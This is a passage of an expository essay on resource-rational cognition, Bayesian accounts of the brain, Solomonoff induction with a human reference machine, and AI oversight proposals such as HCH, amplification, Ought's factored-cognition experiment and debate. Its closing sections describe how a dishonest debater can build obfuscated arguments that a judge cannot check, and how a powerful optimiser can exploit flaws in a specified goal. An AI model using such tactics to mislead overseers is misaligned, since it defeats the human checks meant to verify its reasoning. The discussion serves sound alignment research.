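The driver's best procedure depends on how much each sample reduces net value, which depends on her hardware. If a sample reduces it by 0.05 for her and by 0.01 for a machine, she should take one and the machine should take eleven. Taking one sample is optimal for her brain, but a designer who copied that procedure into the machine would reduce its accuracy from 92% to 70%, and its net value from 0.812 to 0.690. So even if the weaker version of premise 1 is true, premise 4 doesn't follow.

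In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces much of what we think of as intelligence to three human limits. People have only one lifetime to learn, one brain with a fixed capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain directly into another. They learn from a few examples because they can't wait for thousands, break problems into subgoals because they can't plan all the way to the end, and need language and teaching because they can't transfer memories.

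Machines share these limits to different degrees. They can learn from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths calculates that a person would have to talk nonstop for more than 5,000 years to produce as many words. Machines can also copy what they have learned to other machines, and many copies can gather experience at once. The limit on communication therefore applies mainly to machines that have to work separately.

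Machines are more like people in how their computation is limited. Adding capacity costs money, and a self-driving car has to brake in time however large its computer is. But a machine with many processors can draw eleven samples in parallel in about the time it needs for one. The extra samples require more electricity and equipment but add little delay, so Vul and colleagues' argument for deciding quickly is much weaker for such a machine.

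Griffiths's example of the Rubik's cube shows how much the best method for a person can differ from the best method for a computer. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves for every position, but the solutions fill a huge lookup table with little pattern. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and proceed by subgoals, such as completing one side first. Despite the extra moves, these methods are better for someone who has to remember them, though a robot that already had the table would gain nothing by copying them.

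Some machines do face all three limits. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe, which has little power, has to act on its own, and can exchange only a little information with Earth after a long delay. He expects such a machine to think more like a person, and he thinks studying how people cope with their limits could help engineers build systems that learn quickly and think efficiently. An engineer can use Lieder and Griffiths's formula for any machine by replacing the brain's abilities and computational demands with the machine's.

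### Anchoring as a reasonable place to stop

Resource-rational analysis has also given a new explanation of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. On this account, people begin with a rough guess and improve it in steps. Each step takes time, and later steps usually help less, so it makes sense to stop before the error is gone.

For instance, suppose a first guess is 40 units too low and each adjustment halves the error. If the penalty is 1 point per unit of error and 4 points per adjustment, the first three adjustments are worth making because they reduce the penalty for error by 20, 10 and 5 points. The fourth would reduce it by only 2.5, so the best estimate is still 5 units too low. If the penalty is 8 points per adjustment, it is best to stop after two and accept an error of 10 units. The estimate is always biased toward the starting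 point, and the bias grows as the penalty for taking time increases.

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman tested this prediction in two experiments published in 2018. They controlled what participants knew about the quantity they were estimating, and separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted their guesses less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether they came up with the starting number themselves or the researchers supplied it. If anchoring were just a fixed defect, these incentives shouldn't have changed it. The result doesn't show that people adjusted by exactly the right amount, since someone who always adjusted half as much as she should could respond to incentives in the same direction.

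*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* offers a similar explanation of why people easily remember dramatic events and give them so much weight. A driver may forget a safe trip home but remember a crash. If she has time to consider only a few possible outcomes, it may be best to include the ones that matter most, even though she will then overestimate how often they happen.

### The Bayesian brain

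Some researchers make the stronger claim that the brain follows Bayes' rule or something close to it. According to this "Bayesian brain" hypothesis, the brain combines its expectations with noisy sensory evidence and gives each the appropriate weight. Bowers and Davis, who reject the hypothesis, illustrate it in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* with the example of seeing someone on campus who looks like your friend John. If John works there, it probably is John. If he is a neighbour who has never visited the campus, you should be less confident, and if he died 20 years ago, you should be certain it is someone else, however strong the resemblance.

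Predictive processing is a proposal about how the brain might do this. On this view, higher areas of the brain constantly predict what lower areas will report, and the lower areas send back mainly the differences, called prediction errors. The brain uses these errors to revise its expectations, and a reliable signal causes a larger revision than a noisy one. In a simple case, with bell-shaped uncertainty about a single quantity, the rule is:

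new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the observation, where variance measures uncertainty. Suppose you expect your phone to be straight ahead, at 0 degrees, but its ring seems to come from 30 degrees to the right. If the sound has twice the variance of your expectation, K is 1/(1 + 2), or one third, and your new estimate is 10 degrees. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has extended the idea to action, since an animal can also reduce its prediction errors by moving so that its predictions come true.

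People who get the medical-test problem wrong could still have Bayesian brains in this sense, because the hypothesis mostly concerns perception, movement and everyday guesses. Evidence for the hypothesis does not establish predictive processing, which adds a claim about the steps the brain uses. In Marr's terms, "the brain approximates Bayes' rule" is a claim at the computational level.

### Can such accounts fit any behaviour?

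Bowers and Davis attacked these theories in 2012. They accept that Bayes' rule is the right way to calculate probabilities, but deny there is good evidence that minds and brains use it. A modeller has to choose the prior, the likelihoods (how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis) and the value of each outcome. Bowers and Davis argue that there are so many ways to adjust these choices that a modeller can make almost any behaviour look optimal after the fact. They compare the results to "just so" stories.

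The medical-test problem shows how easily this can happen. A physician who answers 95% looks irrational, but if she assumed that half of the people who take the test have the disease, Bayes' rule would give 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%. A modeller could add that this prior fits physicians' experience, because they mostly test people who already have symptoms. That explanation may be true, but one answer can't confirm it, because some prior would have justified nearly any other answer.

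Bowers and Davis add that Bayesian models seldom predict behaviour better than simpler theories in which people use heuristics that work fairly well. Both kinds of theory imply that people will usually do well, so good performance doesn't favour either. Bowers and Davis consider the evidence from neuroscience even weaker, because although mathematicians have shown how groups of neurons could do Bayesian calculations, there is little or no evidence that they do. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* uses case studies to make a related criticism, that the apparent success of these models depends too much on which tasks and which versions of the model researchers select.

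Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that Bowers and Davis have misunderstood the aim. Most Bayesian modellers work out the best solution to a problem because, if people behave similarly, it may explain why they do. They aren't trying to prove that people are optimal. Griffiths and colleagues say that experiments can refute particular Bayesian models but not the general approach, and that the same is true of the theory of evolution by natural selection and the germ theory of disease. They add that other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, though these are less visible.

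Griffiths and colleagues also point out that modellers can measure a prior instead of inventing it. The researchers who asked people about cakes took their prior from real baking times, which left them much less room to adjust the model after seeing the answers. Griffiths and colleagues also cite experiments in which neurons combined signals from different senses, taking into account how reliable each signal was.

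In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) reply that modellers in practice treat a successful model as evidence that people are close to optimal, whatever they say about their aims. A good explanation of why people behave as they do is useful to psychologists even without that claim, but an engineer who wants to copy the brain in a machine because it reasons well needs the claim to be true.

Resource-rational analysis is open to the same objection, and it gives the modeller something else to adjust, the penalty for computation. If the driver takes one sample, a psychologist can conclude that the penalty is 0.05 per sample. If she takes three, it must be 0.03, and if she takes eleven, it must be 0.01. Any odd number of samples is optimal for some penalty. To test the theory, the psychologist has to measure the penalty separately, or change it and predict what the driver will do next. The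 theory passed the second kind of test in the anchoring experiments.

The theory has also failed a test in experiments where people watch moving dots and judge which way most of them are going. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a person should gather to earn the most points per second, and according to Lieder and Griffiths, people gather more than that. A modeller could explain this by supposing that people dislike making mistakes, but would need new evidence for that. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer their theory as a way to model the mind, not as a new standard for judging it.

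## The brain as the starting point for induction

Bayes' rule requires a prior, and the laws of probability leave the choice of prior almost entirely open. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general prior for predicting any sequence of observations. It favours hypotheses that are short when written as computer programs. Their length depends on which computer runs them, and one suggestion is to use a human brain as the computer.

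### Why a learner needs a bias

Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. You learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and you have to guess what it does to 0. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that about 288 quintillion rules fit those three examples, and that exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. Someone who starts out treating every rule as equally likely therefore has no reason to prefer the natural guess, which is 0, and would learn nothing about the answer from any number of examples for other inputs.

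A learner can't solve the problem of induction by looking at which rules turned out to be right in the past, because predicting the next rule from earlier ones is the same problem again. The No Free Lunch theorems show that a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. It therefore needs an inductive bias, a preference for some hypotheses that doesn't come from the data.

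### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's bias is toward short programs. His method needs a universal machine, U, which is a computer that can run any program and can imitate any other computer if it has the right instructions. This is the reference machine. The method has four steps:

1. Write the observations so far as a string of 0s and 1s, x.
2. Treat every program for U as a hypothesis about where the string comes from.
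3. Give a program that is L bits long a weight of 2^(−L), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit.
4. Discard the programs whose output disagrees with x, and use the weights of the rest to predict the next bit.

In symbols:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p that make U print a string beginning with x

P(next bit is 1, given x) = M(x1) / M(x)

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and x1 is x with a 1 on the end. The sum excludes programs that only add unused bits to one it already includes.

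For example, suppose only three programs fit the data so far. Two of them, 10 and 12 bits long, print 0 next, and the third, 13 bits long, prints 1. Their weights are 1/1,024, 1/4,096 and 1/8,192, in the ratio 8:2:1, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 10/11, or about 91%. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any data, but the long ones have little weight.

No computer can carry out the full calculation, because no general method can determine whether a program that has not yet printed x ever will. Solomonoff induction is therefore an ideal that real systems can at best approximate.

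*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states a strong guarantee for the ideal. It uses a score, where lower is better, that adds up −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to each thing that happened. Giving the correct bit a probability of 50% adds 1 point, and giving it 100% adds none. A weighted mixture of hypotheses never scores worse than any one of them by more than −log₂ of that hypothesis's weight. If the best hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the mixture scores at most 1,000 points worse, however long the data go on.

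### What the invariance theorem leaves open

The length of the shortest program that makes U print x is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, K_U(x). The invariance theorem limits how much it can change from one reference machine to another. Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff discovered the theorem independently, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). It can be put this way:

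|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

The number c depends on the machines U and V but not on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python. If a programmer writes a Python interpreter in Lisp, she can turn any Python program into a Lisp program by putting the interpreter in front of it. So the shortest Lisp program for x is longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of the interpreter. A Lisp interpreter written in Python gives the same kind of bound in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

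The theorem applies only to machines that can run each other's programs with a fixed increase in program length, and some universal machines can't. The lecture notes describe one that reads each program as a row of tally marks, so it might need a million marks for a program that is 20 bits long on another machine.

For any two fixed machines, c eventually becomes negligible as the string grows, but c has no upper limit over all pairs of machines. For example, we could change a Python interpreter so that the program "0" prints the whole of *Hamlet*, while a program starting with 1 runs the rest as ordinary Python. The new machine is still universal. Programs for everything else become one bit longer, but the shortest program for *Hamlet* shrinks from hundreds of thousands of bits to one. The same change with a longer string could produce an even larger difference. Sterkenburg notes that if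 we choose the string first and the machines afterwards, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything".

The constant c can matter even more when a system only approximates Solomonoff's prior. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) bounds the extra error when engineers train a predictor using one reference machine and test it using another. The extra error is at most some multiple of c + 4ᶜ × η, where η measures how far the predictor fell short of the ideal in training. When c is 10, 4ᶜ is about a million, so η has to be below a millionth or so for the bound to be useful. When c is 1,000, 4ᶜ has more than 600 digits, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee, though the predictor might still do well.

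### A person with an endless notebook

Yudkowsky argues in *Occam's Razor* that the length of an English sentence is a poor measure of complexity. He was answering the writer Robert Heinlein, who mocked the common advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts by suggesting a very short one: "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." That sentence is short only because it relies on a listener who already knows what ladies, streets and witches are.

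A contributor to the forum LessWrong asked why the human listener shouldn't be the reference machine. In this proposal, the reference machine, U, is a simulated human in an empty room with an endless notebook. The programs are instructions in English, and the human writes down, in an agreed code, the observations they imply. Heinlein's sentence has 48 characters, or 384 bits at 8 bits per character. A Python program expressing the same hypothesis would be vastly longer, because it would have to spell out how people, streets and spells work.

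This human would count as a universal machine. One possible instruction is to run a given Python program, and a person with enough paper can work through the steps by hand. Python can express any computation, so the human can perform any computation. This requires an idealised human who never dies, gets bored or makes a mistake, and a computer must be able to simulate the whole arrangement. Speed doesn't matter, because Solomonoff induction puts no limit on running time.

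The instruction "Run this Python program:" takes 192 bits, so no hypothesis needs a description more than 192 bits longer on the human machine than in Python. Translating in the other direction adds an enormous number of bits, because Python can run the human's programs only with a simulation of a human mind. Compared with Python, the human machine therefore slightly lengthens the descriptions of some hypotheses and greatly shortens those of others, namely the ones people can describe briefly.

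### How long a head start lasts

Suppose the witch hypothesis is 1,000 bits shorter than a rival and so starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight. Each observation multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. An observation that is twice as probable under the rival therefore halves the odds in favor of the witch hypothesis, which removes one bit of its advantage. After 1,000 such observations the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after 1,010 the rival is 1,024 times as probable.

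| How strongly each observation favours the rival | Bits removed each time | Observations needed to cancel 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 9.97 | 101 |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 to 3 | 0.42 | 2,410 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 0.14 | 7,273 |
| Not at all | 0 | Never |

Whether 1,000 bits is a lot depends on the subject. A video camera records more than that in a fraction of a second, but nobody is likely to make 1,000 useful observations about why a particular barn burned down.

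The witch hypothesis does badly on detailed evidence because "she did it" doesn't specify what she did. A minute of video might take up 60 million bits. There are fewer than 2³⁸⁵ instructions of up to 384 bits, so instructions that short can pick out only a tiny fraction of the 2^(60,000,000) possible videos, however much the human knows. To match the actual video, the instructions have to describe it, and some hypotheses shorten that description more than others.

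Suppose a hypothesis about light and moving objects takes 50,000 bits to state, but the human can then describe each second of video in 900,000 bits instead of a million. After half a second of video, the hypothesis has saved as many bits as it took to state. Yudkowsky similarly writes that an explanation shouldn't get credit for fitting the facts merely because it fails to prohibit them. So a human reference machine wouldn't make anyone believe in witches regardless of the evidence. It would mainly affect judgements about rare events, like the fire in the barn, where there is too little evidence to correct it.

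### A prior that has already seen the evidence

A prior should come before the evidence, but an adult brain has already learned a great deal, so it is closer to a posterior. Using it as a prior can therefore count the same evidence twice. Suppose a woman began by thinking two hypotheses equally likely, and her childhood observations favoured the first by 10 to 1. If an engineer builds a system that uses her adult brain as the reference machine and then gives the system records of her childhood, it will arrive at odds of 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

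The engineer can avoid this by supplying only new observations. Using today's posterior as tomorrow's prior is fine, and Bayesians do it whenever they learn something. But the brain is then no longer the starting point for induction, and we need to know whether it drew the right conclusions from what it had already seen. There is some reason to doubt that it did, since the physicians ignored how rare a disease was.

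Using a newborn's brain would remove one lifetime of learning but not what evolution put there. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each of which follows one of the possible rules for the numbers 0 to 18 and survives a day only if its rule gives the right answer for that day's number. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up, all the survivors get those three right. But if the first generation contained every rule in equal proportion, the survivors will do no better than chance on a new number. Evolution must therefore have begun with a bias, which Ebtekar and colleagues suggest arose because molecules more often form simple computing devices than complicated ones.

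### Whether Python is any less arbitrary

Another complaint is that an explanation involving a witch scores well on the brain only because someone chose a machine that already contains the concept of a witch. The word "witch" is short because people have had many reasons to talk about witches, whether or not witches exist. A reader commenting on *Occam's Razor* takes the opposite view, arguing that Norse tribespeople would have done badly if they had judged explanations by the length of Turing-machine programs, because their own language contained useful information about their surroundings. The commenter considers English "a fine choice" of reference language for the same reason.

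The commenter is right that built-in assumptions can help. But whether they do depends on the world, and we can't settle that by looking at how short a sentence is in English. For example, a language that helps predict the weather may be useless for explaining a fire.

Python also has built-in assumptions, since people designed it to make common tasks easy to write. But anyone can read the interpreter's code to see what it makes easy, while nobody can inspect a brain as thoroughly. The small universal machines in textbooks are even easier to inspect. However, proving that one of them is the simplest would require a measure of simplicity, which would depend on another reference machine. Someone could even build a universal machine on which its own description is shorter than that of any other universal machine.

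Researchers have tried to escape this circle. In 2010 Markus Müller let universal machines imitate one another at random, favoring short interpreters over long ones, and looked for a stable long-run distribution that would show which machines were natural. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, report that no such distribution exists. They also consider requiring a short interpreter in each direction between a proposed machine and a standard one. If Python were the standard, the human would pass this test in one direction and fail in the other. Someone still has to choose the standard, however. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought some subjectivity was desirable.

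One can also avoid choosing a universal machine by accepting only predictions that hold for all of them. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach to defend a theory based on Solomonoff's prior. This is consistent, but for any finite amount of data and almost any continuation, some universal machine favours that continuation, so the predictions that hold for all machines concern only the long run.

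### When the learner also has to act

Someone who acts may never see the evidence against a bad prior that someone who only watches would eventually see. Leike and Hutter demonstrate this with AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI uses a version of Solomonoff's prior to predict the consequences of its actions and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

One bad reference machine leaves AIXI with no preference among its actions. Suppose the agent lives for m steps and makes a yes-or-no choice at each. The machine begins every program by reading m extra bits, one for each step, and reverses the agent's choice wherever the bit is 1. Every pattern of reversals has the same weight, so no choice changes what AIXI expects to happen.

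Another bad machine makes AIXI obey an arbitrary rule, such as "never leave the room". Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary prior and imagine a world that matches its predictions while the agent stays in the room, but gives no reward once it leaves. Their new prior puts about 99% of its weight on that world and 1% on the ordinary prior. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the expected reward for leaving is below 0.01, so AIXI stays as long as it expects more than 0.01 from staying. While it stays, the imagined world and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so the 99% never changes, as in the last row of the table.

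The two reference machines differ little by the usual measure, since the bad machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the good machine's programs. A passive observer could cancel a 7-bit advantage with seven observations that each favoured the rival hypothesis two to one, but this agent never makes those observations. The laboratory rats that avoided a flavour after one illness were in a similar position, because they couldn't discover that the flavour was safe without trying it again. If human fears work in the same way, an agent with a human reference machine might inherit them.

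Therefore, for any reference machine, there is another that makes AIXI perform almost as badly as possible when its performance is measured using the first. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and recommends more exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a time as if it were true. Exploration reduces the agent's dependence on its prior, but Leike and Hutter warn that it has a drawback. An agent that explores enough to correct any bad prior has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and some mistakes are irreversible.

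### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior usually answer the charge that the reference machine is arbitrary by saying that predictions based on different machines almost certainly converge as data accumulate. They answer the charge that nobody can compute the prior by saying that we can use approximations. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that they can't give both answers, a dilemma that Sterkenburg also discusses.

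Hilary Putnam argued that any predictor a computer can run will fail on some sequence that follows a definite rule. A second program can compute the probability that the predictor gives each possible next bit, then output a bit whose probability is 50% or less. Repeating this step generates a sequence on which the predictor never does better than guessing. Different computable approximations of the ideal predictor can fail on different sequences, so nothing guarantees that two of them will ever agree. Only the ideal version guarantees agreement in the long run, and no computer can run it.

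Sterkenburg is more sceptical. He argues that any working predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some reference machine, so advising engineers to approximate it gives them very little guidance. He also doubts that the preference for short programs is what makes the ideal method reliable. Its guarantees come from giving some weight to every hypothesis, and they would hold under many other ways of distributing that weight. He recommends studying the biases of actual learning methods and asking what kinds of data they suit. On this view, a case for using the brain as the reference machine is a case for human biases, and its strength depends on how well those biases work.

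### The brain as background knowledge

Ebtekar and colleagues defend Solomonoff induction in terms of how accessible information is, without claiming that any machine measures simplicity correctly. They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest instruction that leads to the information. Someone who has memorised *Hamlet* needs only the title, someone with an internet connection needs a web address, and someone with neither needs the full text. They call everything a reasoner can consult its "information vantage point", q. Their prior favours short programs that can look things up in q.

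They prove a limit on how far any rival predictor can outperform this one. Using the same score as before, and leaving out a constant that depends only on the underlying machine:

score of the prior with q − score of the rival ≤ information about the data that the rival's code adds to q

So a rival can do much better only if its code already contains relevant information that the reasoner lacks. The choice of machine also matters less, because any better machine the reasoner has access to is already part of q.

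A brain's contents fit naturally into q. They make witches easy to refer to, but they do the same for the laws of optics if the brain's owner has studied physics, so an explanation that invokes a witch loses much of its advantage over one that uses optics. Textbooks, measurements and other people's programs can also go into q, so the brain has no special status, and a machine that can consult these sources has a richer starting point than a single person. The theorem describes an ideal that nobody can compute, and it doesn't guarantee that anything in q is relevant to the next problem.

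People still use their brains as an anchor when they call a Python interpreter natural and the *Hamlet* machine rigged. Almost everyone would make that distinction, although no theorem supports it. That agreement is good evidence of what people find easy to think about, but it is evidence of what is likely to be true only where evolution or experience has fitted human thinking to the subject. Such a fit is more plausible for falling rocks than for subatomic particles.

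## Human judgement as the building block of a larger reasoner

Most of the physicians who got the medical-test problem wrong could have calculated 5% of 99,900 if asked. Some proposals for trustworthy machine reasoning rely on people's ability to answer the small questions within a problem they would get wrong as a whole. These proposals combine many small human judgements into a much larger structure, which is meant to reason better than any one person while remaining as trustworthy as a careful person answering a simple question.

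### One question and many copies of Hugh

The best-known proposal is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", which the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man called Hugh can ask a machine questions, and the machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

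Suppose someone gives Hugh the medical-test problem, with its 1-in-1,000 disease and 5% false-positive rate. He has a few minutes and has never heard of Bayes' rule. He might proceed like this:

1. He asks how many people in 100,000 have the disease and test positive. A copy answers 100.
2. He asks how many of the others test positive. The copy who gets this question splits it again. One further copy tells him that 99,900 people are healthy, another works out 5% of that, and he reports 4,995.
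3. Hugh asks what share 100 is of 5,095. A copy answers about 2%, and Hugh gives that as his answer.

Every step is easy, but Hugh had to think to ask about the healthy people. If he had asked only for 100% minus 5%, a copy would have correctly answered 95%, and Hugh would have passed on a badly wrong answer. He could ask another copy to check his plan, but that copy is also Hugh and may overlook the same thing.

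The definition may not determine a single answer, because the copies go on forever. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that many patterns of answers might satisfy it, some of them weird. For instance, if Hugh always passed the question on and repeated the reply, both "yes" and "no" would be consistent with the definition. A tree with a fixed number of layers avoids this, because the people at the bottom have to answer unaided.

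Nobody can copy Hugh, so a trained model would have to stand in for him. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained one way to do this, called iterated distillation and amplification. Engineers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then does larger tasks with the model's help, and a second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. Each round adds a layer to the tree that the newest model imitates.

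### A goal defined by centuries of thought

Christiano's earlier paper, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), proposed using one brain for much longer, to supply a goal rather than an answer. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*).

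*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, describes Christiano's proposal, in which someone makes a mathematical model of a single human brain, then specifies an environment where that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is to maximise U, the utility function the brain would arrive at. Nobody has to run the simulation. The essay compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but impossible to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number closely, and the hope is that an AI could estimate U similarly.

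The brain is only an anchor here, since the machine that pursues the goal need not resemble it. Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

This approach depends on the imagined person staying sane and well-meaning. The best argument for expecting this is that her designers could give her far better circumstances than any real philosopher has. They could choose someone kind and thoughtful, free her from illness and deadlines, and give her any book or computer she wanted. She would also have time to find her own mistakes, whereas designers who write down a goal directly have to get it right using today's moral understanding.

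But nobody knows what three hundred years of thinking would do to a human mind. It might go mad, or reach a monstrous conclusion and feel certain of it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* allows that the brain's moral views might become stable in the long run, but that wouldn't show they were right, since delusions can also be stable.

The essay's main objection is that the engineering decisions conceal moral ones. Hungry people are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But people may sympathise with those who suffer partly because they have been hungry themselves, which is a reason to include it. The designers also have to decide whose brain to use and how long to let it think, and each decision could change U. People have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years, but they have no intuitions about how long to run a simulated philosopher. Combining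 many people's brains, as Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" might do, would make the choice of person matter less, but the designers would still have to make the other decisions.

Even a small mistake in U could be serious, because a powerful machine would look for the highest-scoring actions, including those that score highly only because of the mistake. For example, a utility function that treats laughter as a sign of happiness works well until a machine discovers a drug that makes people laugh. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it.

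HCH reduces the danger of madness by giving each copy of Hugh only a few minutes or hours of work. The drawback is that there may be no copy that understands the whole problem. HCH therefore works only if hard questions can be split into parts that a person can judge, and if the errors in those parts don't build up.

### Whether hard questions come apart

People already solve many problems in pieces. A reader can check a long mathematical proof one step at a time, and someone who works on a question for ten years does it a day at a time, relying on her notes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano consider it plausible that an argument people can check step by step, though it might be very long, could support much of what an AI model knows. Dividing mental work into small pieces that are easier to check or automate is called factored cognition.

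Barnes and Christiano also give the best reason for doubt: a lot of expertise comes from experience, not step-by-step reasoning. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may correctly sense that one approach will become messy without being able to say why. They think an expert can justifiably be 90% confident about far more things than he or she could demonstrate to a layperson in a reasonable time. Length is another obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short when an AI judges each step, but have too many steps to write out when a human judges them.

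Very small pieces cause a different problem. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that people at the bottom of such a tree contribute little if they only carry out literal-minded tasks, and that it is then unclear why one shouldn't train a machine to do the whole job directly. Human judgement was supposed to make the structure trustworthy, but someone who only works out 5% of 99,900 contributes none. Larger pieces leave more room for judgement, but they also let people make the mistakes they make on whole problems.

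### How errors build up

Suppose each person in a tree asks five questions, and there are three layers below the top. The tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 nodes. If each node has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.99¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.21, or 21%

One remedy is to give every question to three people and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them are wrong:

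3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that all 156 majorities are right is then 0.9997¹⁵⁶, or about 95%. But the improvement depends on the three judges making different mistakes.

| Judges at each node | Chance that a node is wrong | Chance that all 156 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 21% |
| Three, with independent errors | 0.03% | 95% |
| Three, with a tenth of each judge's errors common to all | 0.12% | 82% |
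| Three, with half of each judge's errors common to all | 0.51% | 45% |
| Three, with the same blind spot | 1% | 21% |

Exact copies of Hugh asked the same question in the same circumstances will all give the same answer, so they belong in the last row. Different people do better only if their errors differ, and many human errors are systematic. On Tversky and Kahneman's symptom problems, 91% of physicians made the same mistake. If three judges each independently have a 91% chance of being wrong, taking a majority vote raises the chance of a wrong answer to about 98%.

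But the final answer can be right even if some nodes are wrong, because people may notice when an answer they receive makes no sense. Suppose each person still has a 1% chance of making her own mistake but also catches 90% of the wrong answers that reach her. The chance that the top answer is wrong is then about 1.9%, and it stays below 2% however many layers are added. If she caught none, that chance would be 79% with three layers and would keep rising with more. With five questions per person, errors stop building up across layers roughly when people catch more than four in five of them. A reasoner built from human nodes can therefore work despite frequent mistakes if they are easy to spot.

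### Judging film reviews in fragments

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see only a fragment of an argument can collectively tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert picked out quotations that undermined the argument.

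Each judge saw a single step, with a few hundred characters of text, and estimated how likely the claim was given the evidence. At least four judges assessed each step. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. They analysed 49 trees and 2,722 judgements.

People who saw only the claims did no better than chance, guessing correctly on 20 of 51. With subclaims and quotations, the best scoring rule accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Trees with quotations but no subclaims reached 65%, too small a difference to show that the subclaims helped.

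These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the data. With another rule, the accuracy of the deeper trees fell to 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought's staff had also written the claims to suit small trees, so the results provide little evidence about harder questions.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Nine false claims passed under the rule the researchers used to study errors, and in eight cases the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the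 review, and couldn't use a quotation to show that something was absent. Hugh made the same kind of mistake when he failed to ask about healthy people.

The same rule also rejected 12 true claims. In six of them, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a critic can spend two paragraphs describing a film's avant-garde scenes without using the word, and a few short quotations may not show that the film is avant-garde. Ought expected larger trees to help, but had not yet tested them.

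### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano studied debate, in which two debaters defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The debaters choose which part of an argument to examine, so the judge follows one path through the tree of arguments instead of reading all of it. Debate should work if the honest debater can lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

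Researchers recruited people to debate physics problems. They chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them. The researchers blocked several dishonest tactics. For example, when a debater relied on an ambiguous phrase, the opponent could ask one of the debater's teammates what it meant. The teammate had seen only the earlier part of the debate, so he couldn't choose whichever meaning had since become convenient.

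They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build an argument so that both sides know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault. Their example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can prove that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and the number itself. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number.

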